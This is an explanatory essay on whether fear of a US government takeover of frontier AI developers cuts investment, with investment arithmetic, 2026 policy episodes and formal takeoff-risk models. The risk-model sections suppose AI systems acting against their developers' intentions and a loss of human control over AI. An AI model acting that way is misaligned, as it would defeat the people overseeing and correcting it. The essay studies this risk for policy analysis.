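# Does the fear of a state takeover, by reducing investment in AI, make AI safer or more dangerous?

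## What does it mean for a feared state takeover to reduce AI investment?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They build with private money, much of it from outside investors. Their models now matter for cyberattack, intelligence work and military planning, so officials and scholars have begun to ask how long governments will leave such companies in private hands. A takeover is any step by which a state gains ownership or control of a developer, from a forced equity stake to full nationalization. The United States has not nationalized any frontier developer. But investors commit money years before they see a return, so expecting a takeover can change what they fund, even if none comes.

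Much of the recent progress in AI has come from scaling, or making models more capable by spending more on computing power, data and research. Less investment should slow scaling, at least in the country where investors fear a takeover. People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree on whether this would be good. Some think the world would use the extra time to make AI safer, while others expect investors to move their money to places where AI development would be more dangerous.

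### What the money buys

Most AI investment buys compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion. Of this, $4.1 billion went on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers and $2.9 billion on staff. Revenue was $4.5 billion, less than half of what the company spent. At OpenAI, research and development alone cost $19.18 billion in 2025, more than the company's revenue, and TechSpot reported that $10.59 billion of that research and development spending went to Microsoft. Chinese developers also spend more than they earn, though the amounts are smaller. MiniMax spent about six times its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent more than eleven times its revenue in the first half.

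Anthropic has committed to spend far more on compute than its current revenue can cover, so somebody has to cover the difference. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it was roughly breaking even, with an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its compute commitments stood at $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The company is not short of cash today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, but also expected Anthropic to need more compute than it had ordered. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public.

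Sources disagree about how much a loss of investor confidence would hurt AI development. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on national access to frontier AI, calls the developers commercially fragile because they depend so heavily on market confidence. By contrast, an August 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, using Anthropic as its case, judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. But Epoch AI also found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which used to pay for data centers out of their own earnings, was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. So capital is plentiful for now, but the data center build-out depends on it staying plentiful.

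### How a state can take control

The mildest method is the compelled order. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require a company to accept its orders and fill them before anyone else's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that officials can also use the act to force companies to disclose what their technology can do and, in extreme cases, to impose price controls. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work.) Investors keep their shares under a compelled order, but the shares may not be worth much if the order takes up most of a developer's chips.

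A government can also control a developer by requiring approval for large training runs, choosing who may use a model, or blocking a release. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model meant for the general public, because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. Fortune (2026) treated the restriction as a risk for Anthropic's investors and quoted David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, who thought the investors should have expected government intervention.

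Writers on AI governance call the gradual build-up of such powers "soft nationalization". They expect Washington to add powers as its security worries grow, rather than seize the industry all at once on the model of the wartime Manhattan Project. It would start by requiring reports on training runs, then move on to licenses, security clearances for staff and perhaps seats on the board, and take outright ownership only if all that failed. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a similar progression as already under way in the United States. But the term is easily applied too broadly. Nearly every industry reports to some regulator, and nobody calls a bank inspection nationalization. It seems better to speak of a takeover only when the state, rather than management, decides what the company builds and sells.

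Equity stakes are more visible. A state can buy shares, as the Trump administration did in the chipmaker Intel, or demand them. In 2026, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both expressed interest in stakes in AI companies (PYMNTS, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested a figure of 5% (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Investors can easily price the loss of 5% of their holdings, but any votes or vetoes that come with the state's shares are much harder to price.

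Full nationalization, in which the state owns and runs the company, is the most extreme form of takeover. The Cairo Review describes it as an option for a crisis, because it would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. Some developers are also part of much larger businesses. A government that wanted Google's AI models would have to separate them from the rest of Google or buy the whole company, which is worth trillions of dollars.

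### Why the price matters more than the seizure

Expropriation risk is the chance that a takeover leaves owners with less than their stake was worth. This risk can be small even when a takeover is likely, because owners who expect to receive the full market price have little to fear unless they think the market undervalues the company. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government seizes private property.

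How well compensation protects investors depends largely on which property the government takes. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. Taking all of it would cost the state $200 million, but taking 51% would bring the same control for $102 million. Anthropic separates control from value much further. Under the plan in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the general votes, and a trust holds a special class of stock that elects most of the board. Neither carries any claim on profits. Porcaro argues that a government could seize just these holdings and pay well below $1.4 trillion, the valuation that Anthropic was seeking. Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, but the company would now serve the government's purposes.

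Porcaro concedes that courts might be skeptical of such a new method, that shareholders would sue and that engineers might leave. He does not expect an attempt soon. But investors can value the shares slightly lower even if they think an attempt is unlikely. If the state gains control through regulation, it buys nothing, so the question of a fair price may never come up.

### A data center under threat

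Suppose a developer can build a data center for $10 billion, and it returns $3 billion at the end of each year for five years. Investors could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime, so they discount later payments, here by 10% a year. The five payments are worth about $11.4 billion today, which is $1.4 billion more than the data center costs, so the developer builds it.

The takeover hazard is the chance per year that a takeover happens, given that it has not happened yet. If it is 15% and there is no compensation, the owners receive the first payment with a probability of 85%, the second with 72% and the fifth with only 44%. The payment in year t is then worth 3 × (0.85 ÷ 1.10)^t billion dollars in today's money, and the five together are worth about $7.4 billion. That is $2.6 billion less than the data center costs, so the developer drops it. Raising the discount rate from 10% to 29%,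 with no takeover hazard, would lower the data center's value by the same amount.

If the state pays full compensation, meaning what the remaining years are worth, the project keeps its $1.4 billion surplus whatever the hazard. If it pays half, the owners lose about $0.6 billion on average, and they break even at about 66 cents on the dollar. Without any compensation, a hazard of about 4.5% a year is enough to eliminate the surplus.

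Underinvestment here means that firms invest less than they would if they did not fear a takeover. In the example, a $10 billion data center has to return about $2.6 billion a year to be worth building when there is no takeover hazard, and about $4.1 billion a year when there is a 15% hazard and no compensation. The hazard therefore stops projects that would return between those two amounts, while projects that would return more still go ahead.

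Assuming a constant hazard is a simplification, and it probably understates the effect on investment. Bostrom expects the political temptation to take over a developer to be strongest when it earns enormous profits, especially since such a company would employ few people for its size and might be blamed for job losses elsewhere. Investors who fear this kind of takeover expect to lose some of their best outcomes. A $1 billion stake with a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $15 billion, and otherwise worth nothing, is worth $1.5 billion on average. If the state seizes half of the winners without paying, the overall chance of a takeover is only 5%, but the average falls to $750 million and the investment no longer makes sense. Early investments in frontier developers resemble this example more than the data center.

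### Too little for whom?

This arithmetic counts only the owners' gains and losses. Anthropic tells prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and other people would bear nearly all the rest of the harm from such a disaster. Suppose the data center raises the probability of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of world output. An increase of about one in 70,000 would add enough expected losses to cancel the whole $1.4 billion surplus.

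Nobody can measure a probability that small, and the figure counts only harms. Outsiders also gain from AI through cheaper services and faster medical research, and no developer captures all of that value. So what a firm considers underinvestment may be too much investment for society, about the right amount, or even further below what society would want.

### The argument and the replies

The argument that this fear makes AI safer is that less investment delays dangerous capabilities. Investors who fear expropriation ask for a higher return or stay away, so developers buy fewer chips and run fewer large experiments. The delay gives researchers more time to learn how to control the systems and legislatures more time to write rules, and it doesn't require any government to agree to a pause. Whether a month of delay lowers the danger depends on what people do with it, which is the subject of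 formal models of catastrophe risk.

Capital can also leave the United States. Investors who fear Washington can back developers in other countries, and American developers can move data centers and trained models abroad. Bostrom suggests such a move as a protection, since a government has less reason to attempt a seizure if it knows that it cannot reach the overseas assets. The Cairo Review warns that each increase in Washington's power over American models also makes open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers. If capital and customers leave, American development would slow more than the world's, which might not slow at all.

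Bostrom points out that a leading developer may need to pause once its systems reach some critical level, so that its safety team can build and test further safeguards. It can do so only if it has a large enough lead over less scrupulous rivals. Fear of a takeover could shrink that lead if it hurts careful developers most. They may rely more on outside money, and those that speak most openly about the danger of their own models may also give the state reasons to intervene.

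The fear of a takeover may also change a developer's safety share, the part of its spending or compute that goes to making models safe and protecting them from theft. Customers pay for capability, while much safety work earns nothing this year or next, so a manager who has to cut the budget by 20% may cut safety spending by far more than 20%. The company would then build somewhat more slowly and much less carefully. The safety share could also rise, because a developer that expects an accident to provoke a takeover has a selfish reason to spend more on preventing accidents.

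Whether a fall in investment makes AI safer or more dangerous depends on four quantities. The first is the size of the fall. The second is the leakage rate, the share of a cut in one country's AI development that is replaced by more development elsewhere. If fear reduced American development by 20% and half of that leaked, world development would fall by the equivalent of only 10% of the American total. With a leakage rate above 100%, world development would speed up. The third is who leads afterwards, and by how many months. The fourth is the safety share, the fraction of AI spending that goes to safety. If a developer cut its spending from $10 billion to $8 billion and its safety share fell from 10% to 5%, its capability spending would fall by about 16%, from $9 billion to $7.6 billion, and its safety spending by 60%, from $1 billion to $400 million.

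## Does the threat of takeover actually reduce AI investment?

People who welcome a slowdown and people who dread one both assume that the threat of a takeover makes investors spend less. Economic theory supports that assumption when spending takes a long time to pay back, as in the data center example. But the threat can also make owners hurry. If the state may take a forest or an oil field next year, the owner has a reason to cut or pump more this year. Economists have studied that choice for decades, and some of the best measurements of how owners respond come from natural resources.

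### Oil wells and forests

In *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, Bohn and Deacon (1997) treat expropriation as all or nothing. As in the data center example, the risk works like a higher discount rate. A dollar of next period's income is worth (1 − π)/(1 + r) dollars today, where π is the chance of expropriation and r is the interest rate. Because cutting trees takes little more than labor, a forest owner who discounts the future this heavily cuts them younger and replants less. For oil, theory alone cannot determine whether the risk speeds up or slows extraction. Owners want to pump faster before they lose the field, but pumping takes wells, pipelines and processing equipment, which owners are less willing to buy if they might lose them too.

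No country publishes its probability of expropriation, so Bohn and Deacon estimated ownership security from politics. They took 3,225 yearly observations of national investment and measured how it varied with the type of government and with the frequency of revolutions, assassinations, purges, guerrilla wars and new constitutions. They allowed for income, schooling and trade. Then they combined the political factors into an index, weighting each by its estimated effect on investment, and used the index to explain what happened to oil and forests. The American Economic Review published the study in 2000. The 1997 version gives these estimates:

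| Outcome | Observations | Effect of ownership one standard deviation less secure |
|---|---|---|
| National investment | 3,225 | Lower by 4.3% of national output (the average is 16.3%) |
| Oil wells drilled per year | 643 | About 46% lower |
| Oil production relative to known reserves | 687 | About 25% lower |
| Change in forest cover over five years | 71 | Lower by 2.3 percentage points |

Owners with insecure claims cut down more forest but drilled for less oil and pumped it more slowly. The investment figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bohn and Deacon built the index to fit national investment, so a large effect was almost certain to appear. The oil and forest results are a fairer test, because Bohn and Deacon settled on the index before they examined the resource data.

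One standard deviation is also a very large change, far larger than anything that happened in Washington in 2026. By their estimates, it is roughly the gap between a parliamentary democracy and a presidential one, or a rise of 30 percentage points in the yearly chance of a revolution.

A bigger problem for applying these results to AI is that they compare different countries. Companies drill more in safe countries than in risky ones, but that doesn't show how much drilling falls when one country becomes riskier. When Bohn and Deacon allowed for fixed differences between countries, the index no longer had a significant effect on drilling or production, mainly because it hardly changes within a country. They also examined oil production in 25 countries one at a time and found that the index mattered in only seven. Greater risk went with slower production in four and with faster production in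 Iran, Iraq and Oman.

Frontier AI looks more like oil drilling than forestry, because a developer has to pay for chips and data centers before it can sell anything. A data center takes years to earn back its cost. Individual models pay back sooner, if at all. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that a frontier model depreciates within months, when a newer one appears. If the chance of a takeover is 15% a year, it is about 8% over six months and 56% over five years. The threat should therefore reduce construction and long-term research much more than it reduces training on chips that a developer already has.

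A developer with a trained model and the chips to run it is in a similar position to a company that has already found oil. It can earn more before a takeover by releasing the model sooner or by moving chips from research to paying customers. It can also sell shares while people still want them. In Bohn and Deacon's model, production rises at once when ownership becomes less secure and may fall later, because companies have bought less equipment. *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources*, a later theoretical paper, shows how results could be mixed when several firms draw on one resource and none knows which of them the state will exclude. A takeover threat could therefore raise AI revenue for a year or two while lowering spending on the next generation of models.

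### Washington's threats and proposals in 2026

The first threat was about control over military use of Anthropic's Claude models. The company refused to support mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to The Cairo Review. In early 2026 the Pentagon objected to these limits and threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic comply. It also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep defense contractors from using a company's products in their Pentagon work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed the designation (MLex, *Anthropic confirms official US supply chain risk designation*). In the court case that followed, Anthropic said government retaliation could cost it billions of dollars (MLex, *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*).

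By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune reported. On August 27 a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. For investors, this blacklisting was a quite different risk from a compelled order, which would have come close to a takeover by putting the state in charge of part of what Anthropic does. The blacklisting drove customers away, so an investor who marked the company down for lost Pentagon contracts was not necessarily afraid of a takeover.

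In June politicians began to talk about public ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% tax on the companies, payable in stock, in an op-ed titled *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. On June 5 President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In remarks quoted by Roll Call (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*), Trump spoke of giving "pieces" to the American public but did not name a percentage or a price, both of which investors would need to work out how much they could lose.

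Sanders made a much more specific proposal on June 18, when he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, including income from AI data centers, chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Each company would have to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own half of it. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, and its existing owners would lose half their stake without being paid.

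The state would get half of every class of stock, which at Anthropic includes the special shares that carry control. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. The commission could not use the fund to rescue a failing company. Large companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

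The bill also has a rule on later share sales that would probably deter more investment than the initial tax. Whenever a company issued shares to new investors, it would have to issue the same number to the state. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the initial tax, with private owners and the state holding half each. It sells $10 billion of new shares to build the $10 billion data center from the earlier example, which is worth $11.4 billion. The company is now worth $111.4 billion, but the new investors and the state each hold $10 billion in new shares. The old shares have therefore fallen from $100 billion to $91.4 billion, and the original private owners, who hold half of them, have lost $4.3 billion. They would gain only if the data center were worth more than $20 billion, twice its cost.

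If the company paid for the same data center out of its own cash, its private owners would gain $0.7 billion, half of the surplus. So a company with enough cash could still build under the bill, while a developer that depends on selling shares would have to give up many projects. Stock for employees also counts as a new issue, so a company that paid an engineer $1 million in shares would have to give the state another $1 million in shares.

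In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from his office, Sanders said the American people "must have the ability to slow" AI development. Opponents of the bill also expected a slowdown. American Action Forum, a policy group, argued that it would slow innovation, and The Center Square quoted analysts who thought it would send companies abroad. But Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, so investors had reason to treat it as a small chance of a very large loss.

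In early July, Sam Altman then reportedly suggested giving the state a 5% stake. This could serve shareholders as a kind of insurance. If giving up 5% lowered the chance of losing half by more than ten percentage points, they would come out ahead on average. But a voluntary gift could also make a later demand for more seem normal, in which case it would give them little protection.

On August 23 Schneier and Sanders proposed that the United States nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if financial markets reject them. They would turn the companies' research arms into national laboratories and run the data centers like public utilities, without a "golden parachute" for executives or investors. Shareholders of a collapsing company have little left to lose, so this plan should deter them less than a plan to take over successful companies. Lenders might worry more, since in an ordinary bankruptcy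 they could claim the remaining assets.

### What investors did

Investors kept putting money into Anthropic while it fought the Pentagon's designation in court. In late May the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, according to Particle News. It had also secured gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and had rented a large data center tied to Musk's operations. On June 1 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale. AllMind noted that Amazon had raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock in its second-quarter accounts.

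By November Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 45% above the May figure. Trump's remarks, the restriction on Fable 5, the Sanders bill and the case for nationalizing failed developers had all come in between. Investors may pay less than Anthropic is seeking. Still, Anthropic had committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, and the big cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow. Companies that expected an uncompensated takeover soon would be unlikely to spend this much.

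Schneier and Sanders wrote in August that Nvidia's stock was slumping and that SpaceX's had fallen sharply within weeks of its initial public offering. They thought investors had begun to doubt whether AI would ever be profitable enough. They did not blame politics or takeover fears for either fall, even though SpaceX owns xAI, one of the three companies that Trump had named.

Anthropic's IPO filing includes 93 pages of risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The Pentagon is among them, according to Nolan. The company also warns that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely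 warn about policy changes, especially if they work for the government.

Porcaro thinks Anthropic's filing may not mention the risk that the government could seize control of the company. Lawyers usually list anything that shareholders might later sue over, and this filing even mentions human extinction, so if they left out seizure, they probably thought it was remote. But they may also have wanted to avoid describing a legal route to seizing their own client. The filing is weak evidence of what investors believed, but it suggests that Anthropic worried more about losing customers and facing hostile regulators than about a government takeover.

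### Why the effect is hard to see

Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by late May. A company whose sales more than triple in a few months will gain value under almost any political threat. If investors gave the Sanders bill a 5% chance of becoming law, they would expect to lose 2.5% of their stake, or about $24 billion at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion. Without the bill, the valuation would then have been about $989 billion, but nobody could detect that difference from the May valuation alone. Mowshowitz reported that in October prediction markets lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4% after its third-quarter results, so one piece of ordinary business news had a bigger effect than the 2.5% loss in this example.

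Changes in interest rates also make it harder to detect the effect of takeover risk on investment. In the data center example, raising the discount rate from 10% to 11% lowers the project's value by 2.5%. A 0.9% annual risk of takeover without compensation lowers it by the same amount. To detect a risk of that size in investment figures, a researcher would need to know investors' required return to within a percentage point, and that return moves with government bond yields and investors' appetite for risk.

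Doubts about profits could easily be mistaken for fear of a state takeover. Schneier and Sanders list several reasons for doubt: customers are learning to use fewer tokens (the units of text that developers charge for), the leading models perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. Any of these would reduce investment even if the US government promised never to take over a developer. If spending falls in 2027, the totals will not show whether doubts about profits or fear of a takeover caused the fall.

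Politicians become more interested in owning AI developers as the developers become more valuable, so threats and investment can rise together even if each threat reduces investment a little. When Trump explained why the public might get a share, he said of AI that "there's so much money and it's so big." A cut in investment can also take time to show up in the data, because companies order chips and reserve electricity long before they use them. Much of the construction under way in 2026 was decided before the Pentagon dispute, and a cut that investors decided on in June 2026 might first appear in construction figures in 2027 or 2028.

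Share prices would allow a better test, but Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that faced the most direct threats, had no publicly traded shares when the main proposals came out. If Anthropic's shares were traded and their price fell within minutes of a surprise vote on the Sanders bill, while the rest of the market did not move, the fall would be a fair estimate of what investors expected to lose. Researchers could also compare a threatened developer with its rivals, though rivals can gain from its trouble. For example, when the Pentagon moved its work away from Anthropic, it promised its forces "a diverse suite of AI capabilities", which meant more business for other suppliers.

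### How large a cut does the evidence support?

Nobody has yet observed a fall in American AI investment that clearly came from the threat of a takeover. The events of 2026 show that the threat has not scared off most investors, but rapid growth could be hiding a modest cut. To estimate its size roughly, suppose investors act as if there were a 2% chance each year of a takeover without compensation, which is about as costly to them as a 4% yearly chance of losing half their investment. A data center would then be worth 5.5% less, and it would have to earn about 6% more each year to be worth building. If investment falls by the same percentage as the required earnings rise, the cut is also about 6%. If it responds twice as strongly, the cut is about 12%.

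The actual cut is probably smaller. Particle News reported that customer demand was straining Anthropic's supply of compute. While chips are scarce, a slight fall in what developers are willing to pay may lower the price of chips before it lowers the number installed. Investors may also expect some compensation for a takeover, which would reduce the effect further. A cut of 0 to 10% seems reasonable for 2026, more likely in the lower half of that range. The upper half depends on an assumed risk of takeover that nobody has measured.

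That estimate applies to proposals that most investors expect to fail. If the Sanders bill passed, or if a president seized a developer without paying, investors would no longer consider expropriation unlikely. Bohn and Deacon's 46% figure for oil drilling is a better guide to what might follow, although it comes from comparing countries whose ownership rules had differed for decades.

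## When does slower scaling make AI safer?

The threat of a takeover probably cut American AI investment by no more than 10% in 2026, and perhaps not at all. A cut would give safety researchers more time, but people would also use existing models for longer, and some of those may be dangerous. Slower scaling makes AI safer only if what people learn in the extra time reduces the risk by more than the longer use of those models adds to it.

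The economist Li Gan models both effects together in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers a takeoff period in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research. The period starts when an AI can do machine learning engineering without human help and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, it lasts 18 months. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control over AI or a failure on a similar scale.

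### From compute to danger

A developer's compute doubles every six months in the model. At full speed the developer puts 50% of it into capability research, which trains stronger models, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Call the amount of compute K, the share for capability research x, and capability F, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. Capability grows at the rate

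dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^½

The term φ(F) measures how much a model of capability F helps research. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start. Because the exponent is one half, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. Since compute and models both improve, progress accelerates sharply. Capability takes about 15 months to get halfway and about three months to cover the rest.

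Safety research meanwhile adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

Here s is the share of compute that goes to safety research, and y(s) equals 1 at the usual 5%. Gan sets σ, the productivity of safety research, at 0.086 a month. Half of the learning needs no compute of its own. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising that share from 5% to 20% makes learning 1.5 times as fast.

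Knowledge lowers the hazard, λ, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets is state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. Each month of use gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions, so this danger adds up over time. The second term is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. This danger adds up with how far capability advances, however long that takes.

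Knowledge protects against both hazards by multiplying them by e^(−S). A year of safety research at the usual share adds 1.03 to S, which cuts every later hazard to e^(−1.03), or about 36%, of what it would have been.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of λ over the whole takeoff, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

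Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. The group offered both numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe. Gan also runs the model at 25%, and notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%.

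### The value of a month

If the developer puts less compute into capability research, the takeoff ends later, in month T:

e^(γT) = 1 + (0.50/x)^½ × (e^(18γ) − 1)

The constant γ is ln 2 ÷ 12, because the speed that compute adds to research doubles every 12 months. Suppose the research share falls from 50% to 25%. The factor (0.50/x)^½ is then 1.41, e^(18γ) is 2.83, and the right-hand side is 3.59, so T is 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore delays the end by only about four months, because a slower developer reaches each stage later and has more compute by then. The probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%.

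The value of a month is the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. It equals H′(x)/τ(x), where H′(x) is the hazard a little more research adds and τ(x) is the time it saves. At full speed the value is 0.083, so one month of delay would lower the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. In the 25% scenario the value is 0.017, so a month of delay would lower the probability by a little over one percentage point.

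The 0.083 is the net result of two effects. In the extra month, new safety knowledge lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.108, while longer exposure to models in use raises it by about 0.026. An extra month helps less in a shorter takeoff. If the takeoff lasts nine months and is just as dangerous overall, each month with a given model carries more risk, so the increase from exposure grows to 0.064 and the net reduction falls to 0.046.

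The estimated benefit of slower scaling depends entirely on σ, which represents how much a month of safety research lowers the danger of AI. Nobody has measured this, so Gan derived σ from another of the AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers. The group supposed that risk could fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated this regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with compute held constant, and chose the σ that produces the 40%. The model therefore cannot be used to test whether safety research works, only to calculate the value of delay from an assumption about how well it works.

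### When delay adds danger

If safety research achieves nothing (σ = 0), a slower developer still makes the same total gain in capability, so total step hazard stays the same. But it spends longer at every level of capability, so total state hazard rises. Gan (2026) proves in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a constant limit on research then always makes a catastrophe more likely, as long as models in use carry some danger. For example, cutting the research share from 50% to 7.7% lengthens the takeoff to 30 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

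The value of a month turns negative well before σ reaches zero. If the danger at full speed stays at 75%, the knowledge effect shrinks in proportion to σ while the exposure effect stays the same. The two effects cancel when safety research is about a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, so that a month of it removes about 2% of later hazard instead of about 8%. If current safety research achieves less than that, a general slowdown does harm, at least in this model.

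Very productive safety research can also make delay less valuable, because it leaves less danger to remove. Bostrom (2026) found a similar pattern using a different model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which examines how long to wait before launching an AI far more capable than people. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and waiting brings little if safety barely improves. The longest waits make sense when safety improves slowly but steadily.

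Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) concludes that the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly chance of some other disaster. Suppose a launch today has an 80% chance of going well, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe from other causes is 1%. If another year of work would raise the 80% to 82%, the gain is 2.5% and waiting is worth it. If it would raise it only to 80.4%, the gain is 0.5% and the launch should go ahead. By this standard, slower scaling helps only while safety research keeps producing useful results, and it must produce more of them as other dangers grow.

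*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) criticizes models in which a world that stops developing is perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, stopping leaves people exposed to it. Further development can bring protective technology sooner, and it makes societies richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety. The paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. An earlier version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) also argued that acceleration shortens the time a society spends at each level of technology, which is the logic of Gan's state hazard.

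Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is about speeding up all sectors together. Fear of a state takeover mainly slows AI, and much of the work that could protect people from AI, such as developing better defenses against engineered diseases, could continue at nearly its old pace. So their argument is a good reason not to assume that slower is safer, but it does not imply that slowing AI alone would be dangerous.

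### Safety research on a smaller budget

A developer that chooses to slow down can move compute from capability research to safety research, while one whose investors hold back has less compute for everything. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) makes an explicit assumption that is generous to the second case: safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not on the amount. In this model, a developer that loses 10% of its chips but keeps its 5% safety share does capability research more slowly and learns about safety as fast as before.

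This might be roughly right if safety research mainly needs clever people and time. But the AI Futures Project notes that some kinds of safety research need large amounts of compute, either for experiments or to monitor models while they run. Suppose instead that losing 10% of the compute for safety slows learning as much as a 10% lower safety share would in Gan's formula. Only half of the learning uses compute, and that half follows a square root, so learning as a whole slows by just 2.6%. Gan's equations then give these results for a 10% cut that lasts through the whole takeoff:

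| Case | End of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Month 18.0 | 75.0% |
| 10% less compute, safety learning as fast as before | Month 18.6 | 73.8% |
| 10% less compute, safety learning 2.6% slower | Month 18.6 | 75.0% |
| 10% less compute, safety research achieves nothing | Month 18.6 | 75.4% |

The last row keeps the danger from full-speed scaling at 75% so that the rows are comparable. Even the small loss of learning in the third row cancels the whole benefit of the delay. The same happens with a much larger cut, in which a developer loses half of its compute. The probability falls to 66% if the developer learns about safety as fast as before, but stays just below 75% if learning slows in the same way. These cases assume that the developer devotes the same share of its resources to safety, although a company short of money may cut safety first.

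The delay is also short, at 0.6 months in the table, or about 18 days. If the developer keeps serving its paying customers in full and takes the whole cut out of research, capability research loses about 18% of its compute and the delay grows to 1.1 months. If the cut begins years before the takeoff, the developer runs about four weeks behind throughout, because compute that doubles every six months takes that long to grow by the missing amount. If safety learning were unaffected, those four weeks would lower the probability from 75% to about 72%.

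Four weeks is short compared with the time that strict safety would require. Gan considers capping the hazard at about 1.6% a month for each of three developers. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the most capable models would be 57 times the combined cap. At the productivity Gan assumes, lowering it to the cap would take at least 17 months, even if every chip were used for safety research. The fear of a takeover could provide only a small part of that time, unless the fear became much stronger than it was in 2026.

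### Early months and late months

In Gan's calibration, three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the capability range, which a developer at full speed crosses in the last three months. A funding squeeze adds very little time to that half. A 10% cut delays the developer by 18 days, but about 16 of those days come before capability reaches the halfway point.

The AI Futures Project objects that limits holding research to a constant percentage of compute add most of their extra time at fairly low capability. The group cares most about slowing down late, when it expects that moving too fast will be most dangerous and that smarter AIs could help most with safety research. It sees one reason to want more time at low capability. If developers cannot stop rivals from stealing or copying their models, weaker models give rivals less to take.

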